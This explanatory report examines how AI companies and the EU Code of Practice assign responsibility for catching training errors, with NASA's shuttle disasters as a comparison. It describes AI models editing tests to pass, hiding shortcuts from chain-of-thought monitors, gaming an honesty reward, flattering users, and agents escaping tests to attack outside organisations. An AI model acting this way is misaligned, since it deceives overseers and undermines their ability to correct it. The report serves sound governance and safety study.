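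Early in training, a coding assistant might write in its reasoning that it cannot fix a function and will edit the tests instead, and a monitor that reads the reasoning would catch it at once. Later, the assistant might make the same edit without comment. The monitor would then have to find one suspicious change among perhaps hundreds of legitimate ones, and even then it couldn't easily tell a deliberate cheat from a clumsy repair. The training error therefore weakens one of the main tools staff would use to find out that something had gone wrong.

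In the passage that Cheng quotes, Google does not say who checks which text a grader can read, who found the error, or when. It says it analysed an "existing" run to estimate the effect of such training, so the analysts probably came to the run afterwards. The comparison run suggests that someone had corrected the setting by then. The passage does not indicate that anyone raised a concern and was overruled, as the testers of GPT-4o were.

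### The same mistake at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has made this kind of error more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought) compiles the company's own disclosures. A technical error let the reward system see the reasoning in about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to a limited set of customers in April 2026. The same error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, without anyone noticing. A separate fault had already exposed the reasoning in under 0.01 per cent of Opus 4.6's samples. The reward system could also see the reasoning of a still earlier model, Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this.

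Redwood Research suspects, in what it labels wild speculation, that many groups were building training environments in parallel, that any of them could make the mistake, and that "nobody was directly responsible" for making sure that none did. It suggests that a person could check for the fault by reading 100 random examples of exactly what the reward system received, which it estimates would take a few hours. With 8 per cent of episodes affected, about eight of the 100 would show the fault, and the chance of drawing none is roughly one in 4,000. The same check would have had at most a 1 per cent chance of catching the smaller fault. That one would need an automated test, such as changing only the reasoning in a stored attempt and seeing whether the reward changes.

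A reviewer reading those 100 examples would also have to know that the reasoning should not be there. Otherwise, even a careful reviewer could see the fault eight times without recognizing it. Redwood adds that Anthropic's safety case for Mythos Preview did not depend much on readable reasoning, and that Anthropic is probably more careful with the parts that matter most.

According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), staff reviewed environments before training for reward hacks and for mismatches between instructions and rewards, and fixed many faults but missed some. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the exposed reasoning to several wrong settings in code that had grown messy. In April the company froze all changes to its production training environments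 for about a month. The teams responsible for monitoring and environment quality rebuilt the shared code, while "environment owners" tested and repaired the environments they had built. Every repaired environment needed a new certification before it could return to training. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of its environments for various faults.

In this role-based model, each environment has an owner, and a separate team checks the owner's work. Even so, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. The company is now tightening the rules for when a reviewer may dismiss a warning.

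Graders were also able to read the models' reasoning in some of OpenAI's training runs. OpenAI discovered this after it built a tool to detect such exposure and scanned its past runs. In its earlier article on Anthropic, Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping reasoning out of training, and mentioned hearing that people at OpenAI put a lot of effort into this. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's findings. For one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of attempts.

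OpenAI concluded that this had probably done little harm. Letting the graders see the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores, and a measure of how well monitors could follow the models stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research mostly agrees, saying that the evidence removes about 80 per cent of the additional concern it would otherwise have had. The remaining doubt is about rare events, because a model that mentioned a dangerous aim in one attempt out of 1,000 and lost reward each time could learn to stop mentioning it without moving the averages. The effect in Google's run may have been so much larger because the grader was penalising shortcuts, which gave the model a direct reason to hide them.

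Redwood also warns against focusing too much on this one error. A model can learn to leave things out of its reasoning because training punishes similar statements in its answers, or because developers trained it on text from an earlier model with the same habit. Someone whose only job was to keep graders from reading the reasoning could do it perfectly and still end up with a model that conceals things.

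### Which job could have caught each mistake

For GPT-4o, the reward designer who proposed using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was well placed to ask whether people might reward flattery. But the harm seems to have come from several changes at once, and only whoever combined them could see them all. That makes the training-run lead the natural person to check how the combined rewards balance. An evaluator should then have tested for sycophancy, since the Model Spec already discouraged it. Whoever approved the release was responsible for the final failure, because they had the testers' warning and let the trial results outweigh it.

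Catching the Google error required no such judgement, because the engineer who connects the grader to the model can check before the run starts whether the grader can read the model's reasoning. People rarely notice their own configuration mistakes, so a second person or an automated test should confirm the setting. The training-run lead should refuse to start the run without a record of that check.

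A training team can also act on an odd sign before it can fully explain it. In February 2026, staff at Anthropic noticed Mythos Preview addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one. The model was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. The warning was again qualitative, but this time the company put it ahead of preserving work. It discarded three days of training, went back to an earlier version of the model and changed the environments.

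None of these accounts identifies an individual decision-maker. OpenAI writes "we" throughout, so a reader cannot tell whether the person who approved GPT-4o's release spoke to the uneasy testers or saw only a summary, or whether any tester argued for a delay. Anthropic names teams and the role of environment owner, but does not say who ordered the rollback or the freeze. Companies have a decent reason to leave out names, since staff who expect to be exposed may report fewer of their own mistakes. That reason hardly applies to job titles, which would let outsiders see whether the person who had the warning had the power to act on it.

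## The EU code of practice: duties divided by role

Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, AI companies should decide and record who is responsible for a model's risks before anything goes wrong. The European Commission published the code in July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Commitment 8 of the code's Safety and Security chapter is probably the most detailed version of the role-based model written for AI companies.

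### A voluntary code and a binding law

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties for model developers on those whose models pose systemic risk, which is roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter assumed that the duties would apply to only about five to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that the threshold might capture hundreds of models within a few years.

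Signing the Code is voluntary. A company may show in other ways that it meets the Act's requirements, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The benefit of signing is simpler dealings with the regulator, described as "streamlined compliance" in the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025).

Legal writers disagree about how much protection companies get from signing the Code. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that following the Code creates a presumption of conformity, so the regulator would treat the company as compliant unless someone showed otherwise. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) says that companies may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but that only harmonised standards, which the EU publishes in its Official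 Journal, create the presumption. This narrower reading fits better with the Code's opening, in the copy hosted by the Future of Life Institute, where signatories accept that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company could therefore fill every role in Commitment 8 and still break the law.

The first 26 signatories included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Mistral, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. Anthropic has also signed. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains Commitment 8. Meta declined, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. These four companies must still obey the Act where it applies to them, but they have not promised to divide responsibility in this way.

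### The four functions

Measure 8.1 requires signatories to define responsibilities for systemic risk "across all levels of the organisation". It names four functions, lets each company allocate them to suit its own structure, and describes a model arrangement. A company that adopts the whole arrangement, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to have fulfilled the measure. A company may choose another arrangement, but it would have to be ready to defend it.

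**Oversight** goes to a committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to an independent council. The Code's term is "the management body in its supervisory function", because some European companies have a single board and others have separate boards to run the business and to supervise it. Executives should not be the only judges of their own performance, and a committee with a defined subject is harder to distract than a full board with a long agenda. Its members would ask whether the company has a procedure for checking graders and whether anyone follows it, but would not read the graders themselves.

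**Ownership** goes to the executives who run research or product development, such as a Head of Research. They manage the risks, the procedures for assessing and reducing them, and the response to serious incidents. They assign narrower responsibilities to operational managers, who may delegate parts of that work further.

The people given this duty have the most reason to hurry, but they also control the staff, the schedule and the computing budget. If a safety department owned the risk, a Head of Research could treat every check as somebody else's demand on the timetable. When the Head of Research owns the risk, the person who wants forty new coding environments by Friday is also accountable for whether anyone has checked them.

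**Support and monitoring** goes to at least one executive, such as a Chief Risk Officer, who under the Code "must not" also run research or product development. This person's staff assess the risks, help the risk owners manage them and monitor how well they do it. The separation matters because an executive whose success depends on a release may interpret an ambiguous test result too favorably. Seniority matters too, because a Chief Risk Officer who disagrees with the Head of Research is not contradicting a superior, as a safety researcher would be. But independence can also leave a monitor out of the conversations where decisions are made, as NASA's safety offices found.

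**Assurance** goes to someone such as a Head of Internal Audit, with help from outside auditors where appropriate. Auditors tell the board or independent body whether the company's risk procedures are adequate, so that the board does not rely entirely on executives. They need to be separate from the monitoring staff, who may have designed some of those procedures, because people tend to be slow to see the faults in their own work.

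An auditor might, for example, pick twenty past alerts and trace who received each one and what they did about it. At OpenAI, this could have shown that news of the agents' message board had not got beyond incident response. But the audit would have had to happen within days of the June alert to make a difference. Audits are better suited to finding that a company regularly loses warnings than to catching a particular lost warning in time.

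Smaller companies may use a simpler version. For instance, one board member can take on oversight, and the board can periodically review the procedures without a full audit department.

### Resources and culture

People who are assigned a responsibility need the means to carry it out, so Measure 8.2 requires the company's management bodies to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to them. Information and computing power are easy to overlook, but a monitor without access to training logs has to rely on the training team's summary of them, and checking a model's actions can take a lot of computing. The Code requires the resources to be "appropriate" to the risks but sets no minimum amounts.

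Measure 8.3 calls for companies to promote a healthy risk culture and gives seven examples of what that might look like. In these examples, leaders explain the safety framework to staff, and people can challenge decisions. Incentives discourage excessive risk-taking. Staff say in anonymous surveys that they know how to raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so. They use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports. The company tells workers each year about its whistleblower policy, and it does not retaliate against those who take well-founded concerns to the authorities.

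A company could do well on the survey and still have a serious problem. The testers who felt something was off about GPT-4o spoke up, and might well have said in a survey that they were comfortable doing so. Checking whether reports lead to appropriate action would reveal more, but somebody would have to follow individual warnings through to the decision.

### The three lines model

The Code's four functions closely follow an older scheme from corporate risk management. The Institute of Internal Auditors popularised it in 2013 as the "three lines of defence" and revised it in 2020 as the Three Lines Model. In a bank, the managers who approve loans are the first line and are accountable for the losses. Risk and compliance staff are the second line, who set limits and monitor the lenders. Internal auditors are the third, and report to the board on how well the other two are working. The three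 lines correspond to the Code's ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance functions, and the board carries out the fourth, oversight.

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett described how AI companies could use the three-lines model. Research and product teams would form the first line, with risk, legal and similar specialists in the second and internal audit in the third. Schuett expected that mapping the roles would expose risks nobody was covering, that checks by separate groups would make safety practices more effective, and that the board would be better able to oversee management. He acknowledged that there was little good evidence on whether the model works, even in industries that had used it for years.

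In a later paper on internal audit at frontier AI developers, Schuett added that auditors could give whistleblowers someone to contact. He also warned that audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on auditors being able to recognise bad practice. The last condition is hard to meet in AI, where an auditor with a finance background could confirm that every grader had a signed review without noticing that the model could edit its own tests.

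### The safety roles at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The three companies had their own safety roles before the Code appeared. The table lists the roles in their 2025 frameworks: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (February). It also includes a pilot that OpenAI began in November 2026. The match with the Code's functions is approximate.

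| Function | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Safety and Security Committee; the board can reverse decisions | Board, with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint directors | Alphabet's board, under its general duties |
| Ownership (final decision) | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | One or more internal councils approve the response to a dangerous capability |
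| Support and monitoring | Safety Advisory Group | Responsible Scaling Officer | AGI Safety Council reviews how the company applies the framework |
| Assurance | Outside assessors (pilot) | Outside review of procedures, about once a year | No named auditor |

All three companies have since revised their frameworks or begun to. Anthropic issued a new version in February 2026. OpenAI still used the Preparedness Framework in September 2026, when it classified its model Astra in *Path to Astra* as having critical cybersecurity capabilities. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was already rewriting the framework by then.

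OpenAI's 2025 framework is the clearest about who can overrule whom. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal safety leaders, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and can do so without waiting for the group. The board can then reverse the decision. Its Safety and Security Committee has had an outside chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, since 2024. The group that works only on safety is therefore the easiest to overrule, while the board, which can overrule the chief executive, sees much less of the daily work.

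OpenAI's reorganisation last summer is harder to judge. Moving biological and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams looks like ownership in the Code's sense, but it would fit the model arrangement only if an executive outside those teams still monitored them. Constantin commented that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI's reply listed research leaders under its head of safety for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement, but none for misalignment. Somebody may well have that job, since a press statement need not list every role, but the omission is notable because OpenAI made the statement a few weeks after its own agents had attacked another company.

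Anthropic gave its monitor more power. Under the 2025 policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive together approved decisions to train or release models, and the company told the board and the Trust about important decisions before going ahead. But in October 2024 Anthropic had given the officer's post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. Kaplan had the authority and technical knowledge that an outsider might lack. On its own, though, his appointment combined monitoring with running research, which the Code's model arrangement keeps separate. Anthropic could still satisfy Measure 8.1 by giving the monitoring to another executive.

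Google DeepMind's framework is vaguer. It mentions three councils, joined by "and/or", that might approve a response plan, so a reader cannot tell which would decide in a given case. Co-founder Shane Legg led one of them, the AGI Safety Council, in 2025. A council of senior people can bring in several kinds of expertise, but sharing a decision can also make it hard to hold any one person responsible, which is known as the problem of many hands.

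Assurance seems to be the least developed function at all three companies, although OpenAI has begun to build it. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire examine the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models. The assessors work on site and can talk to employees, under rules that cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This arrangement could be more thorough than an ordinary audit. To provide assurance as the Code defines it, the assessors would also have to examine the company's risk procedures, and their conclusions would have to reach the board or another independent body.

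### What reaches the engineer

The Code's model arrangement is specific about executives but vaguer about the staff below them. Executives assign responsibilities to operational managers, and below those managers there "may be a cascading responsibility structure". The arrangement does not mention the engineer who writes a reward or connects a grader to a model.

Suppose the Head of Research gives responsibility for coding models to a manager, who asks a reward designer for thirty graders. The manager passes the duty on to the designer, who can carry it out, by also assigning a tampering check, allowing time for it and explaining how to report a failure. If the manager asks only for the graders, the duty stays with the manager, who will probably never read them, even though the organisation chart looks the same in both cases.

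Anthropic's environment owners show that the chain of responsibility can extend to individual training environments. A similar arrangement might have caught Google's misplaced penalty, whereas a Chief Risk Officer would have had little chance of spotting one wrong setting in a training run. The Code permits environment owners but sensibly does not require them, because job titles and training methods change quickly and a rule written for reward designers in 2025 might have been obsolete by 2027. It could still have required companies to show that every important training component has an owner, whatever the owner's title.

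The Code's signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, but Commitment 8 also does not specify who can halt a run while the company is deciding whether they are. The monitoring executive has to support and monitor, which need not include a veto. An owner manages the response to serious incidents, so a Head of Research might have been responsible for OpenAI's decision to restart its tests on 7 July. But at that point the agents had compromised only an internal service, which a company could treat as a near miss or an ordinary security fault rather than a serious incident. OpenAI's later 30-minute rule is narrower than the Code but much clearer about what staff should do.

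Another difficulty is that the Code covers only systemic risks. These include loss of control over a model, so agents escaping from a test environment are plainly relevant. A coding assistant that edits its tests, or a chatbot that flatters people, may seem too minor to involve the risk executives, but minor misbehaviour like this is often the earliest sign of a serious problem. Somebody has to decide when it is serious enough to count, and that judgement may fall to the same engineer whom the Code doesn't mention.

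### Paperwork and named owners

A common objection to schemes like this is that companies will complete the paperwork without changing what they do. Banks provide some evidence for it. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that the three lines model had promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security". The banks had risk and audit departments, but responsibilities had blurred, and staff in those departments lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in revenue and could not stop them.

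The objection is stronger in AI because outsiders have few agreed measures to check companies against. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, notes that compliance still depends partly on companies' own criteria. Companies decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and they do not have to disclose these as decisions. Even a fully staffed risk department could therefore be careful in applying a weak standard. Companies also have some influence over how the Code works in practice. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model developers see EU launch task force*, reported that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had joined a task force, led by the Commission's AI Office, that coordinates guidance on the Code.

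Nobody can enforce a duty without knowing who has it. Each signatory to the code must describe its allocation of responsibilities in its safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. It must also keep track of key risk management decisions and be able to show them on request. These records let an investigator find out who made a decision, rather than being told only that the company made it. For example, the investigator can ask the Head of Research why a test resumed and compare the answer with what the monitoring staff advised.

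The bank commission reached a similar conclusion. It still supported assigning roles but called for stronger personal responsibility, and in 2016 Britain introduced a regime that assigns duties to individual senior bankers. If a breach occurs in a senior manager's area, the regulator can penalise that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The AI Act has no equivalent, because its fines for general-purpose models fall on the company. A Head of Research who neglects the duty faces only whatever penalty the employer chooses to impose, and the employer may have wanted the release just as much.

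The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) analyses how to interpret Commitment 8 and focuses on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. It offers priorities for all three measures and a detailed checklist for the four functions. A checklist helps companies that want to comply but don't know how, but it also helps those that only want to look compliant, unless the regulator asks for evidence that each role has changed a decision.

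### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). There were dozens of recipients, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

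The Commission's language became sharper in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was high time for AI companies "to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

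This is evidence that the Commission will enforce the Act, but not yet that it will enforce Commitment 8. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring how people use models, but did not mention who holds which responsibility. The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone or ruled on whether a company's division of roles is adequate.

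The investigation may also test how early in a model's life the law applies. Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. If they are right, the Commission may be unable to penalise the decisions that OpenAI's staff made in May, June and July, since those concerned research models in training and tests. The Code goes further, because signatories recognise that they should assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. Misalignment is often easiest to correct during development, but a company's promise to look for it then may turn out to be only voluntary.

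Enforcement also depends on the regulator having enough people. When the Code appeared, Soder and Prović warned in *From Code to Compliance* (2025) that its success would depend on political will and the capacity to enforce it. The experts who led the drafting wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They had found talented officials there, but urgent deadlines kept them so busy that it was "nobody's job" to scan the frontier of AI development and work out what it meant for the Office. They recommended a foresight unit to do this.

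## NASA's two shuttle disasters: what a separate safety office achieved

The EU code separates the people who monitor a risk from the people who own it. NASA introduced a similar separation after it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and it had a separate safety office when it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. Each accident killed seven astronauts and led to an official inquiry into who had known of the danger and what they did about it. NASA is therefore a fair test of the role-based model, but it is only one case, and budgets and contractors also changed between the accidents.

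### The seals on Challenger's boosters

Challenger's booster rockets came in segments, and each joint was sealed by two rubber O-rings, the second a backup for the first. In 1977, tests by the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure instead of closing, so the backup might lose contact. In 1982, the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, stopped classifying the second ring as a reliable backup.

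The designers had expected that hot gas would never reach the O-rings, but in November 1981 it eroded one. According to the Rogers Commission's 1986 *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, NASA and Thiokol responded to such damage by increasing the amount they considered acceptable. Thiokol calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed, so the shuttle kept flying with a margin of about 5 per cent.

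In April 1985 a ring in a similar joint, at the rocket's nozzle, lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a launch constraint, meaning the problem had to be dealt with before each flight. He then waived it six times in a row. The senior officials who approved launches did not know about the constraint.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the next morning's launch would be in freezing weather. On the coldest launch so far, at 53°F (12°C), soot had blown past the rubber seals. Rubber stiffens in the cold and fills gaps more slowly. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, asked for an engineering decision rather than a management one, and wanted Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, involved.

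The main teleconference with NASA began at 8:45 p.m. The engineers presented their evidence, and Lund recommended not launching below 53°F. Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, for his recommendation, and Kilminster supported the engineers. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the advice but would not launch against it, so at this point the engineers had in effect stopped the launch.

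Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the existing rules. Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer privately, and the Thiokol staff talked for about 30. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again against launching, using a sketch and photographs. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and one other manager then reversed the recommendation.

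Lund told the Rogers Commission that the burden of proof had been reversed. Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its motors were ready to fly. That evening, Lund said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol could not. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that five of the seals did not fail, so a proof that all of them would fail would have been wrong. The engineers had evidence of a higher risk. Such evidence is a good reason to wait if the people who want to launch have to show that it is safe, but it can never prove that disaster is certain.

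The managers also misread the evidence they had. They looked only at flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear pattern by temperature. Across all flights, damage was more common at lower temperatures. All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 launches at 66°F or above. Nobody at NASA or Thiokol had made this comparison.

NASA's safety, reliability and quality staff were supposed to spot such trends, but nobody invited any of them to the teleconference. After many hours of testimony, the Rogers Commission realised that no witness had mentioned them. At Marshall, the head of reliability reported to the director who oversaw hardware development. At headquarters, the chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency, but only two of his 20 staff worked on the shuttle's safety, reliability and quality, one for a quarter of the time and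 the other for a tenth.

The warning did not get past Marshall's managers either. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, decided not to tell Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme. Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich late that night about the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the seals. Mulloy argued afterwards that his level had resolved the issue and that no launch rule had required him to report it. He may have been right about the rules, but such rules let the people who overcame an objection also decide that nobody else needed to hear it. The launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had known.

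McDonald had kept arguing for a delay until NASA's managers told him it was not his concern. Thiokol demoted him after he testified to the Commission and restored his position only under pressure from Congress.

### The safety office that NASA created

The Rogers Commission recommended a new safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's Administrator, who runs the agency. The office was to have enough staff, independence from the programmes it checked, and "direct authority" for safety throughout NASA.

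NASA carried out much of this quickly. According to NASA's progress report, the agency appointed George Rodney, from the aerospace company Martin Marietta, to run the office. Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center moved their reliability staff out of the departments they had been checking. NASA planned to increase its safety workforce by about 24 per cent in 1987 and 35 per cent in 1988, and was setting up a separate channel through which employees and contractors could report dangers when the normal one failed. It went further than the Commission had asked on one point. GAO, Congress's auditor, noted that a new flight safety panel reported to the head of safety instead of the shuttle programme's manager, which NASA said would make the panel more independent.

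The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the office's head never received the direct authority that the Commission had recommended, and that safety work across the agency still depended on other programmes and centres for money. The auditors had warned in 1990 that safety offices at the field centres got most of their funds from the activities they oversaw. NASA did not centralise the funding, so a safety manager who objected to one of those activities would be objecting to the people who paid for the office.

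In 1996 NASA began handing much of the shuttle's daily operation to a single contractor, which also took over many safety inspections. Another review found in 1999 that the safety organisation was not independent enough. In 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" needed to certify a flight, so that it could stop any launch by withholding its key. This arrangement was not in place when Columbia launched in January 2003.

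### The requests for pictures of Columbia's wing

During Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Film of the launch showed the strike but not the damage. Engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit because its equipment was far better than NASA's.

Bob Page, who chaired the group that examined launch film, took a request for images to Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy. According to a NASA case study (2013), Hale had a top secret clearance, knew the procedure and agreed to help. The Debris Assessment Team, the engineers analysing the strike, also asked for images. One request went informally through a contractor to Lambert Austin, another shuttle manager. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, emailed a second to Paul Shack, a manager in his engineering department. Hale and Austin contacted the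 military, which began looking for suitable cameras.

The requests for images stopped with Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, the managers in charge of the flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that she asked several managers, but not the Debris Assessment Team, whether they had a "requirement" for images, and they said no. At 8:30 a.m. on 22 January, NASA cancelled the request, less than 90 minutes after making it. Ham worried that turning the shuttle for the images would delay its experiments, and notes obtained by the Board record her saying that nothing could be done about any damage. None of the managers in the flight's chain of command had the clearance to know how good the images might be.

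Harwood (2003), in *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish*, reported Ham's reply that she had never received a formal request for pictures. This may well be true, since Rocha's e-mail had gone to Shack. But she tried to find out who had made the request when she could have asked whether the engineers needed pictures.

The engineers then learned that NASA would seek images only if they had a "mandatory need". When the Board asked team members what this meant, most of them shrugged. They had to show that the damage was bad before they could get the pictures they needed to assess it. Thiokol's engineers had faced much the same demand in 1986. Rocha drafted an e-mail calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and citing the NASA posters that urged staff to speak up about safety. He printed it and showed it to a colleague but did not send it, because he did not want to bypass the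 chain of command.

This time the safety staff did hear about the problem. A manager in the headquarters safety office called two safety officials about the possible request. One said he had been told that the strike was "in-family", NASA's term for something within past experience. The other, Bryan O'Connor, NASA's highest-ranking safety official, said he would defer to the shuttle's managers. O'Connor was a former astronaut and had chaired the flight safety panel that NASA set up after Challenger, so he had seniority and knew what had gone wrong before.

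The new office had therefore put safety officials where a warning could reach them, but the shuttle programme still made the decision. Dependence on programme money explains only part of their silence, because the auditors' complaint in 1990 was mainly about the field centres and O'Connor worked at headquarters. He seems to have thought that the pictures were somebody else's decision. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, after hot gas entered the damaged wing.

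### Normalization of deviance

NASA's original specification for the shuttle, quoted by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, did not allow the fuel tank to shed foam. The tank shed foam anyway, the shuttles returned safely, and by 2003 NASA could treat a foam strike as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had already named this process the normalization of deviance in her study of Challenger. People depart slightly from a standard, nothing bad happens, and that departure becomes the standard for judging the next one. A NASA (2006) history volume that includes a paper by Vaughan credits her with helping to persuade the Columbia investigators to give organisational causes as much weight as technical ones.

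Normalization weakens a duty to anticipate problems because it changes what people think they have to report. Aldrich testified that Marshall had not classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the system that would have brought it to his office. People could therefore follow the reporting rule without passing on the warning. An engineer who joined in 1985 would have seen records of many successful flights with eroded rings and learned that some erosion was normal. Feynman compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving one attempt makes the next seem safer.

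The same thing could happen with the coding assistant that edits its tests. If it cheats in 1 per cent of attempts and the release goes well, 2 per cent on the next model may look like a small change from the usual rate. OpenAI's staff may also have been slower to worry about their agents in 2026 because they were used to seeing cheating. A company can guard against this by recording its expectations before training and having someone outside the training team approve any change to them.

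### The independent technical authority

The Board proposed a similar arrangement for NASA. In an extract from its report published by Spaceflight Now, it called for an independent technical authority with complete control over the shuttle's specifications and requirements, and over any waivers to them. It also wanted a separate safety organisation with authority over safety staff at every level. Warwick quotes Board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Under this arrangement, Mulloy could have asked for a waiver but could not have granted himself one.

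NASA made its chief engineer the technical authority in 2004, and he delegated that authority to named senior engineers, each responsible for one kind of system. By 2006 NASA had moved much of this work to the engineering departments of its centres, which remained separate from the shuttle programme. According to a critique published by SpaceRef, NASA endorsed the Board's recommendations too hastily, without first comparing them with the other dangers it was already tracking.

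A review in June 2006 provides the best evidence that the change had some effect. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and O'Connor, still the head of safety, both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might break off its tank again. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, since the crew could take refuge on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged, and Discovery returned safely. O'Connor had deferred to the programme in 2003. In 2006 he still had no veto, but he put his objection on record, and Griffin, who made the final decision, had to answer it.

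We can learn much less from the later safety record. The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without losing a crew, but at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about two in three. NASA had also changed the tank and begun inspecting the shuttles in orbit, so even if safety improved, we cannot credit the technical authority alone.

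A formal power to object also does little if staff stay silent. At the end of the Challenger teleconference, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. *A Silent Safety Program* cites the Board's praise for the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, where managers who hear no dissent are expected to examine the case critically themselves.

### Margins for seals and for AI models

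Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, could cut pieces out of an O-ring and measure how much damage it could take before it stopped sealing. An independent engineer could have compared the damage found after flights with that limit and refused a waiver. Misalignment has no accepted limits of this kind, so a technical authority inside an AI company would have to defend limits that nobody yet knows how to set. For example, nobody knows what rate of test tampering is safe, or at what point a model that cheats on its tests will start misusing a company's servers.

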